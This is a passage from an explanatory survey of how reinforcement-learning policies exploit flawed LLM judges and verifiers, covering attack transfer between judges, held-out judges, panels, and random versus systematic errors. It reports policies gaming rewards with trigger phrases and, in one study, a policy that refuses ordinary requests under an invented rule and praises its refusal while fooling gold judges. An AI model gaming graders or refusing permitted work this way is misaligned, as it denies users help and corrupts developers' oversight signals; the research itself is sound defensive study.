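Calculating the rate also requires a reference label for every answer, except strings that can't possibly be right, and errors in the labels count against the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 16.4% of the answers collected as wrong were correct. They had been mislabeled because the answer key was incomplete or the program comparing answers had missed an equivalence. A perfect judge would appear to have a false-acceptance rate of 16.4% on this set, and a developer who changed the judge to lower that figure would be teaching it to reject right answers.

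For this reason the measure works best in maths, programming and other tasks with checkable answers. For open-ended writing or medical advice, people or other judges must provide the labels. In one comparison in the survey, a weak judge decided whether answers met individual criteria in a medical rubric, and a panel of stronger models supplied the labels. The weak judge credited 10.3% of the criteria the panel considered unmet. That figure measures disagreement with the panel, so an answer that fools both the judge and the panel counts as a correct acceptance.

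Even with perfect labels, the false-acceptance rate can change greatly when the wrong answers come from a different model. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier working without a reference solution accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a strong one, presumably because a strong model's mistakes look more like correct work. A policy's mistakes can change in the same way during training, so developers should measure the rate on wrong answers from the policy they intend to train, and repeat the measurement as training proceeds.

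## Does an attack that fools one judge fool others?

In tests by Lyu and colleagues, the lone opening brace fooled Qwen3.6-35B on most maths problems but almost never fooled Qwen3.8-27B. Transfer between judges helps attackers and makes cheating harder for developers to detect. Someone who wants to cheat a private judge can practise on a public one if the two share weaknesses. A developer who suspects that a policy is cheating its judge can show the policy's answers to a second judge, but this works only if the second judge has different weaknesses.

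### Transfer as a conditional probability

The cross-judge transfer rate is a conditional probability. If S_A and S_B are the sets of attacks that succeed on a source judge A and a target judge B, then

$$T(A \to B) = P(\text{success on } B \mid \text{success on } A) = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A|}$$

Suppose researchers submit the same 100 attacked wrong answers to three judges, and 20 fool judge A, 60 fool judge B and 30 fool judge C.

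| Source | Also fool A | Also fool B | Also fool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 attacks that fool A | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| The 60 attacks that fool B | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| The 30 attacks that fool C | 13% | 60% | 100% |
| All 100 attacks | 20% | 60% | 30% |

Eighteen attacks fool both A and B. They make up 90% of the attacks that fool A but only 30% of those that fool B, so the transfer rate is 90% from A to B and 30% from B to A. Yang and colleagues use the same definition for their stylistic edits and also found that transfer was asymmetric. They conclude that each judge has its own pattern of weaknesses and that attacks don't transfer easily. Their program tailors its edits to one judge, so the edits would be expected to work best on that judge.

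The last row of the table shows the plain success rate on each judge. The transfer rate from C to B is 60%, the same as B's plain rate, so attacks that fool C are no more likely than others to fool B. Attacks that fool A are more likely to fool B, because the transfer rate from A to B is 90%, or 1.5 times B's plain rate. The ratio from B to A is also 1.5 (30% against A's plain rate of 20%), because the two ratios are always equal when both judges face the same attacks. They can differ if researchers optimise a separate set of attacks against each source judge.

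A plain success rate can't replace the transfer rate either. The combined attack that Li and colleagues tested was the only one to rank first on all four judges by every measure. If its 94.55% success rate on single scores held for each of two judges, the transfer rate between them would have to be at least 94%. If its 51.06% success rate on comparisons held for each, the transfer rate could be anywhere from 4% to 100%, depending on how often the attack fooled both judges on the same items.

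Two checks make a transfer rate easier to interpret. As with flip rates, researchers should exclude wrong answers that the target judge accepts without an attack. They should also rerun the successful attacks on the source judge. Verdicts can vary between identical calls, so an attack that worked once might fail the next time on the same judge, and this variation can look like a failure to transfer.

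### Practising on a public model

An attacker who can't query a private judge needs a substitute to develop the attack on. Raina, Liusie and Gales found attack phrases using one small text judge and had mixed results when they tried them on three others. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, tested judges that grade images. Their attack alters images in ways people can't see. They optimised it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, then gave the altered images to a larger model from the same family and to GPT-5. The judges rated how well 750 images matched their descriptions, and the table shows the average rise in score on a 100-point scale.

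| Grading prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (source) | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIEScore | 11.19 | 4.65 | 0.22 |
| T2I-CompBench++ | 11.21 | 6.07 | 0.70 |
| Fooling | 12.98 | 3.62 | 0.02 |

About 40% of the rise carried over to the larger Qwen model and almost none to GPT-5. The evidence is weak for Wang and colleagues' claim that the attack successfully deceives GPT-5. Random noise raised the scores from Qwen2.5-VL-32B by 0.21, 0.27 and 0.78 points under the same three prompts, so a rise of less than a point may be unrelated to the attack. GPT-5 gave the original images average scores between 78 and 84, which left plenty of room for a larger rise.

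The attack did much better against specialised safety judges built on the same open models. Altering unsafe images with LLaVA-1.5 as the source model raised their average score on PerspectiveVision, a safety judge trained from LLaVA, from 26.5 to 60.7. Altering images with Qwen2.5-VL raised their score on a reward model built on Qwen2.5-VL from 34.8 to 61.7. Random noise raised these scores by only 2.9 and 1.9 points. Keeping a fine-tuned version of a public model secret may therefore give little protection, because an attacker can develop the attack on the public model.

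These figures are average score increases, so they show how much of the inflation transfers to other judges but not what share of successful attacks transfers. They also come from one attack on images, so the weak result on GPT-5 is a poor guide to text attacks, some of which have transferred to judges from another developer.

### A second judge as a detector

A held-out judge is one whose scores are not used in the reward. If a policy learns a trick that works only on its training judge, the training judge's scores will rise but the held-out judge's will not.

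Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three held-out judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They trained policies to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A training judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others.

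Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 questions in each field. They looked at newly credited criteria, which are those that the training judge marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. They then calculated the share of these credits that every member of the panel rejected:

$$\text{rejected share} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik} N_{ik} R_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik} N_{ik}}$$

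Here w is the weight of criterion k for question i, N is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise. Mahmoud and colleagues call this an "exploitation rate", but it is a share of new credits, not of all the policy's outputs.

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
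| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, almost two thirds of the new credits were for criteria that no panel member marked as met. The policy in these runs had 7 billion parameters, but the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion.

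The rise from 39% to 65% under GPT-4o-mini is better evidence of exploitation than either figure alone. A judge that scores a borderline criterion inconsistently will give new credits even if the policy hasn't changed, and many of those credits will be mistakes. This could explain part of the initial 39% and much of the steady 15–21% under GPT-OSS-120B, but it doesn't explain why the share kept growing under GPT-4o-mini.

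Results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, fit the panel's verdicts. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 out of 1 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B still scored 0.316 at the end. But GPT-4.1 did the grading, so this check also relies on a language model.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the graders with human experts, using macro-F1, a measure of how well a grader identifies both passes and fails (100 is perfect). In medicine, the panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5, GPT-OSS-120B 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3. The panel matched the experts only slightly better than GPT-OSS-120B, the better training judge, and some of the 15–21% may be the panel's own errors.

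The rejected share can also be too low, because a credit no longer counts as rejected if the trick fools even one panel member. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore describe their figures as lower bounds. A trick that fools the whole panel can't be detected this way at all. They can't rule out such shared blind spots, and one of their results makes shared blind spots more plausible. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two judges made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. A typical error was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

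They also tested a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, although each result comes from a single training run.

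When an exact check exists, a program can replace the second judge. In *SeekJudge* (2026), policies learned to operate computer applications, and a reward model and a rule-based check graded every attempt. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate under the reward model CUAJudge rose by 25.0 percentage points more than the pass rate under the rules. The difference was 4.2 points for the SeekJudge model and 2.9 for OS-Themis. OS-Themis passed fewer attempts than the rules throughout, so checking only whether it was more lenient than the rules would have missed its drift.

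The judge isn't always the cause of a gap between reward and accuracy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 settings where the researchers recorded it, but accuracy on new problems improved by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the study's 12 settings. When they used the correct answers as the reward instead, the larger policy improved by 5.4 points and the smaller one by only 2.2, so the smaller policy might have learned little from any grader.

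### Tricks that also fool the held-out judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes a case where the held-out judge failed. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models to imitate the scores of a "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, and used them as judges to train policies. The gold-standard judge then graded the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

Some of the small judges gave a score without writing any reasoning. Most policies trained with them eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge while their scores from the gold judge fell, which exposed the problem. Other small judges had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning to write out their reasoning before giving a score. Policies trained with these judges earned higher and higher scores from both the training judge and the gold judge, so the training seemed to have worked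 based on the scores alone.

In the roughly 100 answers that the researchers read, one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, consistently refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against them, and then praised its own refusal. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to target this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with different prompts and pairwise comparisons. It scored 89.6% in creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 86.2%.

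A training judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict whether the tricks would transfer. Two versions of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, one trained with access to the gold judge's reasoning and one without, had almost the same agreement with the gold judge (85.9 and 85.1 out of 100). Yet the gold judge gave high scores to the policies trained with the first version and low scores to those trained with the second. Perhaps the first version learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Or perhaps it was harder to fool, so only stronger tricks survived training, and those also worked on other judges. The result with GPT-4.1 gives some support to the second explanation, because neither version had learned from GPT-4.1. But OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share weaknesses.

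Judges can also share a blind spot because they follow the same rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, a panel of three judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something and very little penalised mistakes or padding, so adding more judges with the same rubric would not have revealed the problem.

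Gupta and Joshi say that protecting the held-out judge from exploitation is an open problem. Human labels are the usual fallback. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels on jailbreak attempts, because an attack that searches for responses a judge will count as harmful may find harmless responses that the judge mislabels.

### What a panel adds

If judges made their mistakes independently, a majority vote among many of them would be very reliable. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391. For k judges, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

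$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

At this level of correlation, no number of judges could provide more than 1/φ, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second dataset, the majority vote did worse than the best judge, at 77.7% against 84.2%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

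A third of Kohli's items were ones that people disagreed on most, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of grading model, but its data can't show whether the graders shared a flaw or the human raters followed unwritten conventions. Both studies also concern ordinary mistakes, and judges that make the same ordinary mistakes aren't necessarily vulnerable to the same attacks.

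How much a panel helps against attacks depends on how many attacks fool several judges at once and on how the panel combines the judges' verdicts. Suppose three of the 100 attacks in the invented matrix fool all three judges. A majority vote then accepts 34 of the wrong answers, more than judge A (20) or judge C (30) accepts alone. A panel that requires all three judges to accept an answer accepts only three wrong answers, but it also rejects more right ones. If each judge rejects a different 5% of the right answers, the panel rejects 15%.

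Averaging the judges' scores does not correct a weakness they all share. If three judges give an answer 3, 4 and 5, and an attack adds three points to each score, the average rises from 4 to 7 but the gaps between the scores stay the same. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point mathematically, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds a similar limit for methods that look for contradictions in models' answers. A developer who has people review only the answers that judges disagree on will miss the attacks that fool the whole panel.

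Training against a unanimous panel would also reinforce those same attacks, if the policy ever produces them. Gupta and Joshi note that the methods they surveyed for combining judges have not yet been tested in reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much protection a panel would give. A developer who puts every available judge on the panel also has no held-out judge to check the result.

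## Why can judges with equal error rates produce different training results?

Suppose that before training, two judges both accept every right answer and 10% of the policy's wrong ones. The first judge makes its mistakes at random. The second accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, which 10% of the wrong answers happen to contain. During training, the policy can't raise the first judge's false-acceptance rate, but it can raise the second's from 10% to 100% by using the phrase in every answer.

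*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on something else about the question or answer, such as the presence of a particular phrase.

### Random errors and Youden's index

Let a be a judge's true-acceptance rate, the share of right answers it accepts, and f its false-acceptance rate. Youden's index is J = a − f. (This J is unrelated to the J used earlier for a judge's verdict.) J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

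Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that under random errors the sign of J determines the direction of training. Suppose a share c of the policy's answers to a problem are right. Acceptance earns a reward of 1, so a right answer earns a on average and a wrong one earns f. The average reward over all answers is

$$m = ca + (1-c)f = f + cJ$$

A right answer therefore earns (1 − c)J more than the average and a wrong answer cJ less, so the gap between them is exactly J. Once GRPO has divided by the standard deviation, the gap in advantage in a large group is

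$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}$$

When half the answers are right, this gap is 2 for a perfect judge and about 1.2 for a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The second judge still pushes the policy towards right answers, but less strongly. If J is zero, training favours neither right nor wrong answers, and if J is negative, it favours wrong ones.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. They randomly changed the test verdicts before using them as rewards. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training.

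| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The theory predicts that every run with a positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as a run with perfect verdicts. The experiment doesn't test this because every run stopped after 1,410 steps, but it does confirm the change of direction around J = 0.

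The two runs with a J of 0.3 ended at different accuracies. Rad and colleagues relate this to their formulas for late training, but by those formulas the judge that never rejects a right answer should do better, and here it did worse. The standard deviation explains the difference better. When only a tenth of the answers are right, a judge that accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones gives a gap of 1.64. A judge that accepts 90% and 30% has the same J of 0.6 but gives a gap of 1.25. In groups of eight, the difference is smaller but in the same direction. On hard problems, false acceptances therefore do more harm than false rejections, even when the errors are random.

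### How much random error can training tolerate?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. With some probability p, they reversed the verdicts for a whole group of answers at once. A reversed group has exactly the opposite advantages, so the average signal is the clean one multiplied by 1 − 2p, which equals J. The policy's average score in late training was within one percentage point of the clean run's 0.890 for p up to 20%, and two points below it at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the score dropped substantially.

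The same error rate lowered scores more when the errors reversed verdicts on single answers than when they reversed whole groups. With p at 10%, the best score was 0.864 with single-answer errors and 0.891 with whole-group errors, compared with 0.900 in the clean runs. One likely reason is that reversing a single verdict can put a wrong answer above a right one in a group that is otherwise graded correctly. Only two runs had single-answer errors, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

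Plesner and colleagues also show that two judges with identical error rates and the same average signal can give the policy different mixtures of good and bad signals. Suppose a judge accepts every wrong answer in 10% of groups and rejects every correct answer in 10% of groups. If the two mistakes always happen together, 90% of groups give the correct advantages and 10% give the opposite. If they happen independently, 81% of groups give the correct advantages, 1% give the opposite, and 18% give no signal because every answer gets the same verdict. The average signal is 80% of the clean one in both cases, but its variance is half as large when the mistakes are independent.

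Gupta and Joshi also survey results showing that tolerance for judge errors depends on the model and the training method. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although a J of 0.4 should only slow learning. In another study, random errors lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. That study used a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that training with such a penalty settles at a balance that depends on J, so extra training may not recover the lost accuracy.

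### When the policy can trigger the error

Egashira and colleagues needed a task with an exact checker, so they could add errors to the verdicts and still know which answers were right. They chose sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 from Reasoning Gym, a library of automatically generated problems. Their main policies were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which got about a fifth of the sums right before training. The table shows the percentage of new sums each policy got right after training with different errors.

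| Error added to the exact checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

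Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's accuracy by about three points, whereas accepting wrong answers only when they were near misses lowered it by 16. In the near-miss case, the checker's false-acceptance rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so the advantages were close to zero and accuracy stopped improving, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. The policy kept what it had learned, because getting close to the correct value is still a step towards finding it.

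The two trigger words had very different effects. With "Certainly", the policy began its answers with the word and mostly still did the arithmetic correctly. With "python", it began to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

Early in training, a policy can earn much more reward by using a trigger than by answering normally. If it gets 20% of sums right, an ordinary answer earns 0.2 on average, while an answer with the trigger always earns 1. Youden's index (J) does not reveal this risk because it is an average over the policy's current answers, which training changes. If 5% of the wrong answers contain the trigger at first, J is 0.95, and the theory of random errors predicts almost normal learning.

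A checker that accepts fewer wrong answers can still produce worse training results. Egashira and colleagues cut the range of accepted near misses in half, so that the checker accepted errors on only one side of the correct value. If the correct answer is 400 and the tolerance is 10%, the original checker accepts anything from 360 to 440, and the new one might accept only 400 to 440. The original accepts every wrong answer that the new checker does, and more, so the new checker starts with a lower false-acceptance rate. Yet training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. The likely reason is that accepting errors on only one side rewards a consistent overestimate or underestimate, while accepting them on both sides doesn't.

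Systematic false rejections did much less harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so it initially rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But if a judge rejects every answer to questions on a certain subject, the policy has no way to avoid the rejections and can't learn that subject from the judge.

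The patterns held across three repetitions and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, but they depend on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the other two models did not affect it.

### Conditional advantage

To explain why one trigger causes a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measure whether answers containing the trigger tend to be better or worse than the rest. They use the exact checker to calculate each answer's true advantage A\*. The conditional advantage of a trigger t is the average over the set S of answers that contain it:

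$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

For example, in a group of four answers with two right and two wrong, each right answer has a true advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If a phrase appears in both right answers and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

The researchers then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. These four runs illustrate the main patterns.

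| Trigger | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Sums right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage are part of ordinary, correct working. Training reinforced them along with right answers until the checker accepted nearly everything, and accuracy plateaued. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of solving the sum. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers, but it was less common. Rewarding right answers made it rarer, and the policy never exploited it.

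Conditional advantage therefore helps predict how training will fail, and the phrase's initial frequency helps predict whether it will fail. Initial frequency is related to exposure, which is the frequency of a pattern multiplied by the judge's false-acceptance rate for it. The evidence is limited because each phrase had only one run, and all of them appeared in 5% to 15% of answers at the start, so even the "rare" phrases were fairly common. Calculating C also requires reliable labels for the policy's answers, though only for a sample taken before training.

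### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, while *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors that already existed in MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass all of these tests. An extended version adds about 105 tests per problem, which catch many of those programs.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of these problems, in five runs with the original tests as the reward and five with the extra tests. Everything else was the same. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before seeing the results.

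The weak tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward. But on new problems, graded by the extra tests, the policies trained with the weak tests scored only 0.20 points worse (upper confidence limit 0.75 points). False passes made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. The weak tests kept accepting wrong answers, but the policies did not learn to produce more of them.

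Zhang examined all 2,821 false passes and found that 47.6% were definitely wrong programs. Most of the others failed the extra tests because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits. The weak tests still rewarded many programs with real bugs. In 11.9% of the groups in which any program passed, every passing program was a false pass, so only programs that failed the extra tests received positive advantage.

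The results probably differ from those with the "python" trigger because no single habit gets wrong programs past the tests on every problem. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem usually fails them on another. On the problem that kept producing the most false passes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Models that had not been trained on the tests already made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang concludes that the tests selected existing errors and that the policy did not learn to exploit the tests, although this analysis was not part of the preregistered comparison.

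A check before training also showed where false passes would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the weak tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes in training. False passes made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on the problems the check had flagged and 2.1% on the others.

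Two other small models gave similar results, and 800-step runs with them showed no growth either, but for one of them the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained on the same short problems, so a larger policy, or one trained on longer tasks, could still learn to exploit weak tests regularly.

Wrong answer keys are also tied to particular problems, but they do more damage because they make the checker reject the right answer as well as accept a wrong one. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that real errors in training data are often not purely random. They replaced correct keys with plausible wrong answers from a model. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered scores on five maths benchmarks by an average of 1.5 points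 when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points when all of them were. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used each policy's most frequent wrong answer as the false key. With up to 30% wrong keys, most results stayed close to those with clean keys. Qwen tolerated 70% on maths and science, while Llama got worse at 50%. On one set of maths problems, Llama's training reward hardly changed however many keys were wrong, which suggests that it was learning the wrong answers.

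### How wrong answers crowd out right ones

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, developed a theory of when the wrong share of accepted answers will grow. They assume that the verifier accepts every right answer and that training follows the exact average gradient, without sampling noise. They divide the policy's answers into right ones (G), wrong ones that the verifier accepts (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, a vector s gives the change in the policy's parameters that would most quickly make such answers more likely. If q is the wrong share of accepted answers, that share grows when

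$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term measures how learning the task affects accepted errors. It is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected answers also favour accepted errors over right answers. When it is negative, learning the task helps to suppress accepted errors. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q because accepted errors contribute more to the gradient as they become more common. Growth in accepted errors can therefore reinforce itself, although the vectors also change during training.

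The share of accepted answers that are wrong at the start can determine whether training improves accuracy. In a simulation with a simple policy, accuracy improved throughout when this share was 10%. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning, even though the verifier's reward kept rising.

Moya and colleagues then tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the others. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right.

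If the model began by reproducing that mixture, the verifier accepted 30 of every 70 wrong answers, and J was about 0.57. In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, a policy improved with a J of only 0.3. The important difference is that copying the hint earned a reward every time, whereas a policy can't repeat a random error at will. The example was designed to be easy to exploit, so it shows that training can collapse even when J is well above zero, but not how often this happens.

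The theory may also explain why the false passes in Zhang's study did not grow. They made up only about 15% of rewarded programs, and most looked like honest attempts, so the second term was probably small. Nobody has measured the vectors in that study, so this remains a guess.

Moya and colleagues also prove that accepted errors can't be detected from the training record alone, because the answers, verdicts and gradients would be identical if every accepted answer were right. A developer who sees the reward rise therefore needs some reference labels to know what the policy is learning. In the digit task, checking a random quarter of accepted answers and using the labels to correct training raised the final accuracy to 95.2%.

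### Which result to expect

The studies support different expectations for different kinds of error.

| The judge's errors | Most likely result |
|---|---|
| Random, with J above zero | Slower learning, and lower final accuracy if training is short or has a KL penalty |
| Rejects right answers with a feature that the policy can avoid | A delay |
| Accepts particular wrong answers to particular problems | Inflated reward, with little or no loss of accuracy |
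| Accepts any answer with a pattern common in right answers | A plateau |
| Accepts any answer with a frequent pattern common in wrong answers | A collapse |

These are tendencies, because real judges have several flaws at once. When Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" trigger with the rule against English, Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it away from the trigger and only delayed training. OLMo collapsed under the same combination.

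The reliability of the trigger matters too. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word at all and learned almost normally. Once the policy had become reasonably good at the sums, solving them probably brought more reward than using a trigger that failed half the time.

A policy's score can also decline during training when the judge is a language model. Plesner and colleagues replaced the program tests with judges that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the score then fell to 0.652 while the reward from that judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct answers, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect answers. The study had one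 training run per judge and didn't compare the judges on the same answers, so it can't separate the effect of the error rate from that of the error pattern.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied monitors, which are graders that look for cheating. They found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work during training, and that monitors with random errors did better than others of similar accuracy.

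Occasional use of a trusted checker can help, but how often it is needed depends on the error. In the arithmetic task, when the exact checker was used once every ten steps, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the flawed checker's false-acceptance rate usually rose to 1, because the policy kept using the trigger while also learning to give right answers.

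## Can we predict which flaw a policy will exploit?

Egashira and colleagues usually gave their checker one flaw at a time, but a real judge often has several. Qwen2.5-7B can accept an opening brace on 69% of maths problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. A developer who can't repair every flaw needs to know which one the policy will exploit first. Lyu and colleagues found that they could usually predict this before training a small policy, using one test of the judge and one sample of the policy's answers.

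### Exposure

A pattern's exposure depends on both the policy and the judge. Let p be the pattern's propensity, the share of the policy's answers that consist of it before training against the judge begins, and let FAR be the judge's false-acceptance rate for it. Then

$$\text{exposure} = p \times \text{FAR}$$

Exposure multiplied by the number of answers per training step is the expected number of rewards the pattern earns per step at the start of training. The table shows two invented patterns for a policy that writes 256 answers per step.

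| Pattern | Propensity | False-acceptance rate | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 50% | 5.1 |
| B | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |

A test of the judge alone would rank B as more dangerous, but A yields about seven times as many rewards. The exposures below are in rewards per step.

### Fourteen patterns and seven judges

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on maths problems that have whole-number answers. Each run lasted 300 steps of 256 answers, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. They tracked 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues' test of verifiers and one from the openers Zhao and colleagues studied. For each pattern, they submitted a typical string to the judge on 471 problems, using the same prompt the judge would be given in training.

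Their policy produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the total exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. The researchers therefore planted the patterns before GRPO by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the test strings. They used three starting policies, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This changed each pattern's propensity without changing its false-acceptance rate. They then measured the propensities from 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% as many as a training run uses.

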